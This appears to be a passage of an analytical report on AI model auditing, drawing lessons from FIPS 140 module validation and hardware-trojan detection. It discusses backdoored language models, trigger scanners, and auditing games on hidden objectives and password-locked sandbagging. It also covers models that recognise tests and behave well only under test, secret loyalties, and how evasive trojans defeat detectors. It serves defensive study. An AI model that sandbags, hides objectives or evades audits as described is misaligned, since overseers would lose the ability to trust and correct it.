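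Those experts found the possible trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG from its published design, six years before the Snowden leaks. The failure came afterwards, when NIST kept the generator and laboratories went on testing products against it. A validation programme needs a way to act on a credible warning before anyone can prove sabotage. In this case, proof would have required either the secret value d or the NSA's files.

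### How certificates age

A new certificate stays on the CMVP's Active list for five years. The Go module's, for instance, expires on 12 November 2031. Certificates can also lose Active status when the standard changes. Those issued under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, could remain active until 21 September 2026 at the latest, and the CMVP then moved the remaining ones to its Historical list, as Ivezic (2026) describes in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*. Agencies may keep using Historical modules in existing systems, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* allows them to buy more for those systems, but they may not choose Historical modules for new systems. If the CMVP revokes a certificate, agencies must stop using the module altogether.

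Expiry dates force someone to re-examine old products, but they are a poor guide to when those products become unsafe. The mass move in September was not prompted by any new flaw in the modules, while Dual_EC_DRBG stayed approved for six years after the public warning.

Replacements arrive slowly. On 30 November 2026 NIST listed 181 modules in the review process and another 226 still at laboratories. One solid-state drive had been waiting for review since August 2025. Some of these delays may be the laboratories' fault, since a review can't start until the laboratory has paid the fee. Apple's modules for version 26 of its operating systems were under review while those for version 27 were already listed at laboratories. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that one Intel module spent at least 341 days in the process, 250 of them waiting for a reviewer.

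The delay also holds up security improvements. OpenSSL released software in April 2025 with two new algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, and the certificate followed about 19 months later. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) reports that only 23 of the 854 FIPS 140-3 records in December 2026 covered either algorithm. Even with a certificate, a vendor must make a separate submission to add another operating environment to the tested list.

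The CMVP has tried to speed up validation. In 2024 it introduced interim validations, which rely more on the laboratories' own work, as the consultancy Corsec describes in *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. NIST is also developing a system to submit and check evidence automatically, but Lawlor (2025) said in a talk at an OpenSSL conference that it was still in its pilot phase.

### Patching or staying validated

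If a vendor changes even one line of a validated module, the new version is unvalidated. The vendor has to return to the CMVP, which has different processes for different changes, such as a new name, a new operating environment or a fix for a published vulnerability. Until the CMVP approves a fix, a federal customer can either keep the validated version with its known flaw or install the repaired version, which officially counts as providing no protection.

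OpenSSL's customers were in an even worse position in 2007. The developers could work around the flaw in the random number generator without changing the part of the code with the strictest rules. But they had also found a harmless bug in the required self-test, which they could fix only inside that part, and the CMVP wanted both repairs at once. It also declared the generator non-compliant, which in effect revoked the whole certificate. Steve Marquess, who managed the validation for OpenSSL, called the process "glacially slow", and an announcement forwarded by Metzger (2007) put the delay at perhaps a couple of weeks if all went well.

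The strict rule is defensible because a small change to cryptographic code can do a lot of damage, and an attacker could present malicious code as an urgent patch. The XZ backdoor reached Linux distributors in what looked like a routine release. A faster route for emergency patches would still need someone independent to read the change, which is feasible when the change is ten lines long.

Vendors can also reduce the conflict by drawing a smaller boundary. Oracle has moved the cryptography in its version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, into a separate module. Oracle's *FIPS 140-3 Kernel Module Implementation* (2026) explains that engineers can now recompile the rest of the kernel without changing the validated part. This is sensible engineering, but the certificate covers less of what the customer runs.

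### What an AI programme could copy

Much of this process would work for AI models. An auditor can draw the boundary around one set of weights and the surrounding software. A public body can publish test procedures, accredit laboratories, review their reports and give each certificate an expiry date. Accreditation seems especially useful, since the Illinois law requires audits but leaves the market to decide who is competent to do them. The programme should publish its methods but keep many of the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model on published questions.

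Known-answer tests are the part of module validation that doesn't carry over to AI models. AES has one correct output for a given key and block of data. A request to summarise a patient's notes or advise on a contract has countless acceptable answers, and no standard lists them. Auditors can write tests for narrow tasks with definite answers, such as arithmetic, but a model with a hidden objective could pass them all, and there is no equivalent of the AES standard for testing honesty or loyalty.

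An AI model's output can be checked against a known answer, because the weights, the prompt and the random choices determine it, apart from small rounding differences. An auditor with a copy of the weights could run prompts on it and compare the results with those from the developer's servers. This would be a useful check on whether customers get the audited model. But it has the same limit as the tests of Dual_EC_DRBG, because the weights are the reference and a faithful copy reproduces any backdoor they contain.

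People who write AI standards should also consider which components they require every developer to use. If a standard required developers to train on a particular safety dataset or score answers with a particular grading model, whoever prepared it could influence every compliant product, and a developer who replaced it out of caution would fail the audit. Random seeds, like Q, can have a verifiable origin, which would remove the planter's freedom in the Fourier-feature backdoor of 2022, but a dataset or trained grader can't be derived from a short public phrase. Standards should therefore let developers use alternatives, even if this makes results somewhat less comparable.

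OpenSSL's special test mode is also a warning for AI audits. Auditors may get a version of a model without the usual filters or with different instructions, often for good reasons. They should repeat at least some tests on the version that customers use. This will catch ordinary differences between the two versions, but not a model that can tell it is being tested.

### When the model changes every few weeks

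Validating Intel's module took 341 days. A developer that updates its model every four weeks would release 12 newer versions before a certificate for the first one arrived. Requiring revalidation after every change could keep customers on the old version even when it is more dangerous, for instance because users have found a reliable way to make it help with cyberattacks.

The CMVP handles changes to a module partly by separating those that affect security from those that don't. An engineer can often show that an edit to a program's error messages doesn't affect its encryption. But fine-tuning can alter every weight in a model, and nobody can yet identify which ones matter for safety. Even a small update meant to improve the model's French could change its other behavior, so an auditor has no sound basis for approving it without further review.

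Variants of the same model are a little easier to certify. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Resources* sets out when a vendor can list several similar hardware modules on one certificate. The amount of testing depends on how the modules differ. An AI programme could treat compressed versions of a model this way and require a shorter set of tests for each, but it would have to accept some risk that compression had changed behaviour those tests did not cover.

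Another partial solution might be to draw a smaller boundary, as Oracle did. The software that stores the weights, logs their use, filters requests and cuts off access changes less often than the model, and most of it is conventional code. A laboratory could validate this software and keep the certificate when the weights change. However, some filters are themselves trained models and would need the same treatment as the main model.

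A workable rule for the weights might be a full audit every year and after any major training run, with a fixed set of tests before each update. Urgent fixes could go out at once with a provisional status that lapses after, say, 60 days unless an auditor confirms it. Customers would be able to see which examination each version had received. The fixed tests would mostly catch accidental damage. Someone planting a backdoor would choose a small update between audits, so the controls on who can change the weights would have to be as strict for those updates as for the main training run.

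## Testing for behaviour that appears only on a rare trigger

Anyone can run a product and watch what it does, without a layout file or training records. Laboratories that validate cryptographic modules run them on inputs whose correct outputs they know from the standard. Someone looking for hidden logic has to choose inputs without knowing the trigger, and the simplest way is to choose them at random.

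The toy processor opens its protected memory when a 64-bit register holds one secret number out of 2<sup>64</sup>, or about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>. A trillion (10<sup>12</sup>) random tests would have about a 5 in 100 million chance of including that number. The tester would almost certainly see a trillion correct results whether or not the chip contained the trojan.

Those results do establish something. Suppose a product fails on a fraction p of all inputs. By the same formula as for a sample of chips, the chance of seeing no failure in N random tests is

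(1 − p)<sup>N</sup> ≈ e<sup>−pN</sup>

This chance falls to 5% when pN is about 3. After N tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a trillion clean tests, this limit is about 3 in a trillion. The trojan's failure rate on random inputs is about 50 million times lower, so the chip will almost certainly pass. The limit holds only for inputs drawn the way the tester drew them, and the planter will load the secret number on purpose.

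The same reasoning applies to an AI model. If an auditor samples a million prompts from customers' ordinary use and sees no sabotage, the model probably sabotages fewer than 3 in a million requests of that kind. At a billion requests a day, there could still be up to 3,000 acts of sabotage daily. This limit is useful for a fault that affects ordinary users by accident, and more testing will lower it. It is almost worthless for a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase, because ordinary customers will practically never type the phrase.

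### Exercising a chip's quiet signals

Hardware testers who have the circuit design can do better than random inputs. Most wires in a chip switch often between 0 and 1, but some almost always hold one value. An attacker who doesn't want normal use to set off a trojan will probably build the trigger from these wires. Testers therefore simulate the clean design to find these wires, then search for inputs that push each one to its rare value many times, alone and in combination with others. This would not help much with the toy processor, because each bit of the register is 0 about as often as 1 and only the full combination is rare.

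Testers can also measure a chip's side channels, such as its power use, its electromagnetic emissions and the time signals take to cross it. Added gates draw current when they switch and can slightly slow the wires they tap. The tester compares the measurements with those of a golden reference, using inputs that should make a trojan's gates switch often while the rest of the circuit switches little. Partial activity may reveal the trojan even if its payload never runs. But no two chips are exactly alike, and on a large chip the noise can easily hide the effect of a few extra gates.

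Published detection rates for these methods were often above 90%, but their developers had tested them on trojans placed at random among the rare signals. In *ATTRITION*, Gohil, Guo and colleagues (2022) repeated the tests with trojans designed to avoid detection. They trained a program to pick trigger signals that a tester was unlikely to activate together, without showing it the tester's inputs. The table gives average detection rates for eight simulated designs, the largest with about 190,000 gates. Each trigger combined four rare signals.

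| Test | Randomly placed trojans found | Trojans designed to evade tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 6% | 4% |
| Best method of exercising rare signals | 86% | 25% |
| All such methods together | 86% | 36% |
| Best side-channel method | 55% | 17% |

Some individual results were more extreme. On a circuit for AES encryption, the best side-channel method found every randomly placed trojan but none of the others. As Gohil and colleagues made the triggers wider, the detection rate of the best method of exercising rare signals fell to zero in the three largest designs.

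The imaging exercise on four real chips had the same weakness, because its red team also chose cells at random. A detection rate therefore means little unless the reader knows who chose the faults and whether they were trying to evade detection.

### Finding triggers in language models

Triggers in language models are often less exact than the one in the toy processor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that part of a trigger phrase, or a garbled version of it, often sets off the backdoor. In some models a single token (a word or fragment of a word) was enough. This makes a trigger much easier to find by chance. If a trigger consists of three particular words from a vocabulary of 10,000, a random guess at the whole phrase has a one in a trillion chance of success. If any one of the three words is enough, a random word has a 3 in 10,000 chance.

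Microsoft's scanner uses this looseness along with two other signs. Backdoored models tend to repeat fragments of the poisoned examples they were trained on, and they show unusual attention patterns when the trigger appears. The scanner extracts such fragments and ranks them as possible triggers. Microsoft reports that it worked on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and raised few false alarms. It works best when the payload is one fixed response, and less well when the payload is open-ended, such as insecure code.

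A planter can also train a model not to respond to inputs that only nearly match the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the scanner may miss such triggers, as well as those that depend on context. A backdoor that checks a digital signature, as in the 2022 theorem, would not respond to an approximate signature.

The largest test of such detectors was TrojAI, a programme run from 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. The organisers built sets of models, some clean and some with planted backdoors. Competing teams submitted detection programs, which the organisers ran on models the teams had not seen. They scored each program by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random backdoored model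 as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

The best trigger-reconstruction programs scored about 0.9 on image classifiers in 2020 and 2021. In a language-model round in April 2024, two teams scored 1.00. One of the winning programs, BAIT, searches for the payload instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence tends to complete that sentence with unusual confidence once given its first word, so BAIT tries every possible first word. In a wider test on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT averaged 0.98, against 0.61 for older methods.

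Reese and colleagues nevertheless call today's large language models an unsolved security problem and consider the traditional methods obsolete for them. The language round tested only models with about 7 billion parameters, whose payloads were fixed sentences of 5 to 20 words. A payload such as subtly bad advice has no fixed opening word for BAIT to try. The trigger may also be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, which leaves far too many possibilities to search. The teams also had to do substantial new work each time they moved to another kind of model, so a perfect score in one round is weak evidence that a method will work on the next kind.

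TrojAI's researchers also found triggers that nobody had planted. An image classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise cows, and an attacker can exploit that just as well as a planted trigger. Such triggers make sabotage harder to prove, but an auditor would want to report the weakness either way.

A newer method makes no assumption about what the trigger or payload looks like. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a public model to copy a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns only the ordinary behaviour. They then run both models on new prompts and look for the ones where the activations differ most.

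Prompts that only resemble the trigger in meaning also stand out. One planted backdoor was triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, but ordinary remarks about the books also produced a noticeable difference. The method is therefore a little like measuring a chip's power use, which can reveal a trojan that hasn't been triggered.

Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference for each of eight backdoored models. The rankings scored from 0.40 to 0.91, where 1 means that the most relevant groups all came first. Random orderings averaged between 0.17 and 0.31. These results are encouraging, but the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain some. The method also needs a public model that the auditor is willing to assume is clean. Because some group will always come first,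 an auditor can use a ranking to decide where to look but not to determine whether the model has a backdoor.

### Auditing games

Scanners search for one type of fault. In an auditing game, a red team builds a model with a hidden behaviour, and a blue team tries to identify that behaviour using any method the rules allow.

In a 2025 auditing game run by Marks and colleagues, the model had learned to give answers that the automated graders used in its training scored highly, even where the graders were wrong, and to conceal this objective. Sheshadri and colleagues note that three of four teams discovered the objective without being told what it was. These three could study the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send prompts. The result suggests that access matters, but with one model and four teams it can't show whether the weights or the data made the difference.

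Blue teams did much worse in a game about sandbagging, in which a model conceals how capable it is. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms.

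The blue team of three or four people spent up to 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's activations. It judged one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. The referees then gave it another 80 person-hours and let it train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed but still judged only two of the five correctly, the same score it would have got by accusing every model.

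Training helped because one correct worked answer restored a sandbagger's full performance. However, training sometimes improved a harmless model too, so a sudden improvement did not prove that the model had been holding back.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AuditBench avoids this problem by using an AI investigator, which made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. In one of the hidden behaviours, which has something like a trigger, the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely found this by chatting. It did much better with a tool that makes the model write the user's side of a conversation, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version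 of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

White-box tools have improved since AuditBench appeared in February 2026. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a tool that pushes a model's activations towards honesty while it answers. On the AuditBench models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, the tool raised the investigator's success rate from about 43% to between 83% and 91%, whereas the benchmark's own honesty tool had lowered the rate. However, these models were already the easier half of the benchmark.

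The same kind of game can test other auditing tasks. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors who examined the full record of each research project had trouble telling honest projects from sabotaged ones.

Exercises with planted faults probably carry over to AI better than any other method used on chips. Most other methods need a design document or a golden reference, and a model's weights have neither. In a planted-fault exercise, the red team knows which faults it planted, so it can measure how often the auditors find them. A client can fairly ask for that detection rate before trusting the auditors' clean report on a real model.

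The samples so far are small, though. The rule of three applies to an auditor's misses as well as to a product's failures. An auditor who finds all of 10 planted faults may still miss up to about a quarter of such faults in the long run, and would need about 60 successes in a row to bring that limit down to 5%. Taylor and colleagues accept that ten models and one blue team are too few for statistical guarantees. An exercise should also include clean models, as theirs did, because otherwise an auditor could get a perfect score by flagging every model.

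### Are planted faults too easy to find?

A detection rate is misleading if the faults a red team plants are easier to find than real ones. Red teams usually add a behaviour by briefly training a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which may leave unusually clear traces. A behaviour that developed over a long training run could be spread more thinly through the weights.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for this concern. The researchers trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles led an investigator to the quirk 41% of the time on average. The rate fell to 16% when a new model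 learned the quirk from the answers of one of these models, and to 11% when the researchers had worked the quirk into the developer's original training data, which is closer to how a real fault might arise.

Crude training can also make a model harder to audit, because it can damage the model's general abilities. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that this damage can make a quirk harder to read with the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate calculations into words. Across 19 models, the tool's success correlated at 0.76 with the model's score on a general knowledge test. An unrealistic test model can therefore make a tool look better or worse than it is.

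Red teams can answer the objection by making the faults harder to find and reporting how they did it. Black-box methods mostly worked on the simple models in the sandbagging researchers' trial game but mostly failed in the final game. In AuditBench, average success across all tools ranged from 51% on the easiest type of model to 22% on the hardest, a difference that a single overall figure would have hidden. Szablewski and colleagues recommend using several training methods and reporting how strongly each model shows its behaviour. Wang and colleagues would also check that the model has kept its abilities and that its answers and activations still look natural.

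This reply is fairly convincing for planted backdoors, because a real attacker also has to train the behaviour into a model, and a red team can use the same methods. The detection rate against a skilled red team is therefore a reasonable guide to the rate against a similarly skilled attacker, though an attacker may still invent a better method.

Detection rates for planted faults are weaker evidence about objectives that arise in training, since nobody has a confirmed collection of those objectives to compare with the planted ones. Karvonen and colleagues consider it unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviour will help as much with natural behaviour. Planted behaviour could also be harder to detect than natural behaviour. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained sandbagging directly into the models, so the models did not need to reason about it. A model that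 had to work out when to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, if the auditor could read it. Auditors should therefore not extend detection rates for planted faults to unplanted objectives.

### Models that recognise a test

A hardware trojan can stay dormant while a chip is in its test mode, but its designer has to decide in advance what a test looks like. A capable AI model can recognise a test for itself from clues such as an implausible scenario or a question that resembles a published benchmark. Taylor and colleagues summarise research showing that frontier models can notice such clues and sometimes behave differently as a result. The models can also lower their performance to match a weaker model. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model behaves the same way in and out of tests, although these findings don't show that current models generally use these abilities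 to conceal objectives.

The rule of three gives a weaker limit when a model can recognise tests. Suppose an auditor runs 10,000 tests and sees no misconduct, but the model recognises 99% of them and behaves well in those. Only about 100 tests then show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The upper limit on its rate of misconduct in that situation rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 100, and if the model recognises every test, the results set no limit. The auditor usually doesn't know what proportion the model recognises, and can't rely on a model that behaves well only under test to report it accurately.

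A hidden loyalty may work in this way without any secret phrase. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that the model's judgement can replace the trigger, so that the model acts when it sees an opportunity to help its principal and thinks the risk of detection is low. A tool that reconstructs triggers would then have nothing to find. But only a limited number of governments, companies and people are plausible beneficiaries, so an auditor can give a model the same request many times, changing only who would benefit, and look for consistent favouritism. Each comparison takes far more work than trying a suspected trigger phrase, and a model that recognises the comparison as a test can still answer without favouritism.

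Auditors can make tests harder for a model to detect by replaying real customer requests instead of writing their own. This works well for everyday tasks, which have plenty of records, but less well for the situations auditors worry about most, such as a model gaining control of its successor's training. Such opportunities are rare, so auditors have to invent them, and a capable model may detect the test because the opportunity is implausibly good.

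## Getting assurance without finding the hidden logic

A buyer can skip the search for hidden logic, assume that a part is malicious, and design the rest of the system so that the part can do little harm. The trigger in the toy processor would not matter if nobody could load the secret number into the register, or if another chip blocked every forbidden access.

Any such design needs at least one part that the buyer trusts. Galazka's doctoral thesis on hardware trojans cites a 2016 proof that no protection is possible if an untrusted manufacturer makes every part and can change them at will. The trusted part also has to do some computing, so a buyer can't just wire untrusted chips together.

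### Dividing the work between foundries

In split manufacturing, an advanced foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a foundry that the buyer trusts adds the upper layers. The trusted foundry can use older equipment because the upper wires are thicker. Employees of the advanced foundry see the gates but not how most of them connect. To add the 64-bit comparison, a saboteur there would have to work out which wires carry the register and which one carries the permission bit.

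Design software tends to place connected gates close together, so a saboteur may be able to guess many of the missing wires. Newer attacks have circumvented split manufacturing when it is the only defence, according to *Implementing Trojan-Resilient Hardware from (Mostly) Untrusted Components Designed by Colluding Manufacturers* (Bronchain, Dassy and colleagues, 2018). Split manufacturing makes sabotage harder, but it doesn't give the buyer an upper limit on the chance that sabotage succeeds. It also doesn't protect against a dishonest designer, who knows the whole circuit.

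A buyer can instead order the same chip from two unrelated foundries and run both side by side. A trusted processor compares their outputs and raises an alarm if they differ. If only one chip has a trojan, the comparison exposes the trojan the first time it changes an output. But the chips will agree if both foundries insert the same trojan, or if it was already in the design they received. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) considers collusion between foundries a distinct possibility because there were only 13 top-end foundries at the time, in five countries.

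Adding more foundries helps only if they are independent. Bronchain and colleagues describe a 2017 design for cryptographic hardware that combines parts from k foundries and is secure with probability 1 − p<sup>k</sup>, where p is the chance that a given part has a backdoor. If p is 10%, using three foundries gives a 99.9% chance that the design is secure. But there is no accepted way to estimate p, and the formula fails if the foundries bought the same malicious circuit block or answer to the same government.

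### A slow chip that checks a fast one

Wahby and colleagues propose a way to use an untrusted chip without a second advanced foundry. The buyer orders a fast ASIC (a chip made for one particular task), called the prover, from an advanced foundry, and a slower chip, called the verifier, from a trusted foundry with older technology. The prover returns each result with a proof that the result is correct. The verifier checks the proof, which takes it less work than repeating the computation.

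Their system, Zebra, handles computations that engineers can write as layers of additions and multiplications. The two chips go through the following steps:

1. The prover sends the result of the last layer.
2. The verifier asks random questions that reduce the claim about this layer to a claim about the layer before it.
3. They repeat this for each layer until they reach the inputs.
4. The verifier already has the inputs, so it checks the final claim itself.

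If the result is wrong, the prover has to keep making false claims about earlier layers, and it can't predict the questions. It will almost certainly end with a false claim about the inputs. The chance that a wrong result passes is less than

(⌈log<sub>2</sub> m⌉ + 5d log<sub>2</sub> G) / q

where m is the number of outputs, d the number of layers, G the number of operations in each layer, and q a large prime at which the arithmetic wraps around. With 1,024 outputs, 20 layers of 1,024 operations and a prime near 2<sup>61</sup>, this is less than one in a quadrillion. The limit holds however the foundry has altered the prover and whatever the trigger is.

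Proofs take a lot of computation to produce. In earlier systems, the prover did at least 100,000 times as much work as the computation itself needed, and usually over 10 million times as much. Wahby and colleagues observed that the gap between old and new chip factories can be even larger. India's 800 nm technology, for example, was about 100 million times worse than the state of the art, measured by chip area times energy use.

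"Verifiable ASICs" compared Zebra, including both chips, with running the whole computation on a trusted chip. Zebra was about as efficient for a number-theoretic transform, a common step in cryptography, with 1,024 points, and two to three times more efficient on larger inputs. It was about twice as efficient for several hundred elliptic-curve multiplications in parallel. Zebra is better only if the trusted factory's technology is more than a decade behind the untrusted factory's and the computation has tens of thousands of operations that suit Zebra, which excludes programs full of comparisons or operations on single bits. Even then, it is far less efficient than trusting the fast chip.

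The comparison also leaves out the work of preparing data that the verifier needs. Trusted equipment prepares this data in advance, and the operator receives it periodically on a hard drive. Preparing the data for one run takes work roughly proportional to the size of the whole computation. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby and others, 2017) acknowledges in its abstract, as listed by CPS-VO, that cost calculations for verifiable ASICs ignore this preparation. Zebra's advantage therefore depends partly on having cheap trusted computing elsewhere.

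The US military may not gain much from this design, since its trusted foundry is probably not far enough behind the untrusted one. A country with only very old factories could gain more. Either would have to isolate the prover, because its proofs do not stop it from leaking secrets by radio or through its power supply. The prover can also refuse to work, and its proofs offer no protection against a backdoor in the specification.

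### Testing a chip a secret number of times

*Private Circuits III* (Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert, 2016) introduced testing amplification, a method for getting more assurance from ordinary tests. The method allows for one malicious manufacturer making all the untrusted chips and coordinating the trojans in them. It deals with trojans triggered by a secret input or by a counter after a certain number of runs.

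To block secret inputs, a small trusted circuit called the master splits each input into random shares. In a simple version, the master picks two random numbers, a and b, and computes

c = v ⊕ a ⊕ b

where v is the input and ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit, giving 1 wherever they differ. It sends a, b and c to three different chips. Each share on its own is a uniformly random number, whatever v is. An outsider who enters the toy processor's secret number can therefore no longer deliver it to any of the chips. The chips compute on their shares and exchange masked intermediate results through the master, which combines their final shares into the output.

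A chip could still count its runs and activate its malicious logic only after a million of them. A tester who always runs a million tests would never notice. The tester therefore secretly picks a whole number r uniformly at random from 1 to t and runs r tests. The chip receives random numbers both in the tests and in real use, so it can't detect when the tests end.

Let K be the run in which the chip first misbehaves. If K is at most r, the tester catches the chip. If K is greater than r + n, nothing goes wrong in the first n real uses. The trojan succeeds within those uses only if

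r < K ≤ r + n

For any given K, r must therefore lie between K − n and K − 1. At most n of the t possible values of r fall in that range, so the trojan's chance of success is at most n/t. With t = 1,000,000 and n = 1,000, this is 0.1%. For example, a chip that starts to cheat in run 500,000 succeeds only if the tester stopped after 499,000 to 499,999 tests. Choosing K at random does not help the manufacturer, because the limit applies to every value of K.

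A buyer who needs a smaller risk can use several groups of three chips, test each group a different secret number of times, and have the master take a majority vote. The trojans then succeed only if at least half the groups misbehave within the same n uses. Bronchain and colleagues give the limit for λ groups as

(4n/t)<sup>⌈λ/2⌉</sup>

The factor of 4 accounts for the many combinations of groups that could fail. With the same t and n, using five groups lowers the risk to about 1 in 16 million.

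The buyer has to trust three things:

- the master, which splits the inputs, passes messages between the chips and takes the vote;
- the tester, who needs the correct outputs for comparison and must keep r secret;
- the circuit board, which must prevent the chips from communicating except through the master.

The master can be very small. Bronchain and colleagues estimate that a master for 13 groups needs the equivalent of 337 gates, compared with 2,400 for a very compact AES encryption circuit. A laboratory could therefore inspect the master much more thoroughly than a whole processor.

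Bronchain and colleagues built one group, with its master, from four programmable chips. The board cost $120 and encrypted about 2.4 million bits a second. They estimate that a system with 13 groups and faster connections would cost $640. After a week of testing, it could encrypt a billion bits with at most a 2<sup>−89</sup> chance of error. At the speeds they estimate, the system would encrypt those billion bits in about half a minute, after which the guarantee runs out. This might suit a device that sends short, very sensitive messages, but is unlikely to suit one that encrypts video.

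Unlike Zebra, the majority vote keeps the system working when a minority of groups fail. But the method covers only trojans that communicate through a chip's normal inputs and outputs, so it does not stop one that reacts to a radio signal or leaks a key through the chip's power use.

Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues, in *Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography*, looked for a method with less overhead that uses unmodified copies of a chip and only compares their outputs. Two copies that always receive the same inputs are not enough, because one trigger could make both give the same wrong answers. Their design has 12 copies and randomly chooses which copies receive each input, so the trojans do not all trigger at the same time. If the buyer runs up to t tests on each tested copy, the trojans will probably either be caught or corrupt no more than a small multiple of 1/t of the outputs.

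This works only for chips that need no memory of earlier runs and whose inputs are independent of one another. Chakraborty and colleagues conjecture that two copies would be enough if the master checks them against each other only occasionally. The guarantee might be good enough for a statistical calculation that can tolerate a few errors, but not for an encryption chip, which could leak its key in a single wrong output.

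### Removing a backdoor from a model

Randomising inputs can also protect people from a faulty program. Suppose a program for adding numbers is wrong on a random 15% of its inputs. To add x and y, a user can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it again to add the two results. The random number cancels out. Each attempt uses three queries, so it fails at most about 45% of the time. The most common answer over many attempts is almost certainly correct, and the user doesn't need to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

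*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to models that may have a backdoor, including an undetectable one. The defense assumes that the model is accurate on average, which the defender can check with a few fresh examples. It also requires the correct answers to follow a simple pattern and the inputs to come from a known, uniform distribution. The proofs cover three kinds of pattern.

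In the simplest case, the correct answer is close to a linear function of n numerical inputs. To get a safe answer for one input, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through it, queries the model at both, and extrapolates from those answers to the original input. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median. Each point, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the range of possible inputs. A planter who has corrupted the model's answers at and around the chosen input therefore gains almost nothing, because the defender rarely queries the model there.

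A more familiar defence, randomised smoothing, combines the model's answers to slightly altered versions of the same input. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that it fails against an attacker who corrupts the model's answers to all inputs close to the original.

The method for linear functions needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not grow with n. But extrapolating magnifies the model's ordinary errors. To guarantee an answer within a given margin of error, the proof requires the model's error on most inputs to be 20n times smaller than that margin, or 2,000 times smaller when n is 100. Goldwasser and colleagues use labelled examples to make this requirement grow somewhat more slowly with n when the data has harmless random noise.

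The same approach works for polynomials, using more points on the line, but the errors can grow much faster. For a degree-two polynomial with ten inputs, the proof allows them to grow about 40 million-fold.

The third pattern applies to models whose inputs are bits. Any function of bits is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends on whether an odd or even number of certain bits are 1. The method works if every parity in the sum has a fairly large weight, as in shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits. The defender queries the model to find the important parities, then estimates their weights from fresh labelled examples. The new model has almost the same distribution whether or not the old one had a backdoor.

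All three methods need only black-box access. They also don't depend on why the model is wrong on rare inputs, so they would remove an accidental fault as well as a planted one.

The practical benefit is still small. A buyer who knows that the correct answers are nearly linear could train a clean model, using a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, the method would save perhaps a few hundred examples. It helps more with some functions of bits, where learning from scratch takes much longer than cleaning an existing model. Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and ask whether similar methods exist for patterns that are common in real data. Their proofs do not cover tasks like those of a general-purpose language model.

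### Which AI tasks meet the conditions

These methods work where the correct output is defined and easy to check, or where someone can randomise the inputs without changing the task. An auditor could therefore check whether a particular use of an AI model meets either condition before trying to establish that the model contains no malicious logic.

Writing a computer-checked proof has the first property. A mathematician states a theorem in a formal language, the model writes a proof, and a small program checks every step. If a backdoor makes the model write invalid proofs, the checker will reject them. Like the verifier chip, the checker does not require any information about the model's weights or the trigger.

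The mathematician still has to trust the checker, the computer it runs on and the statement of the theorem. If the model also translates the theorem into the formal language, it could write an easier theorem and prove that instead. People therefore need to read the formal statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. The check also can't make the model produce a proof, and a valid proof could pass with a message hidden in its wording.

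A model can write software together with a proof that the program meets a specification. The proof covers only what the specification states. If the specification did not mention timing, a signing program could provably produce correct signatures and still leak its key through its timing, as the chip in the YubiKey did.

Because a model consists largely of additions and multiplications, an auditor might be able to check its outputs as Zebra checks a chip's, but the proof would show only that the hardware had applied the declared weights, including any backdoor in them. Splitting the prompt into random shares would not help either. It would hide the trigger from each chip, but together the chips would still compute the model's response to it.

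Open-ended advice meets neither condition. Suppose a minister asks a model whether to buy a new radar system from a domestic company or a foreign one. No specification defines the right answer, and checking the advice properly could take as long as working out the answer from scratch. The minister's staff also cannot replace the companies, prices and military needs with random ones and then recover the answer to the original question, because each change makes it a different question.

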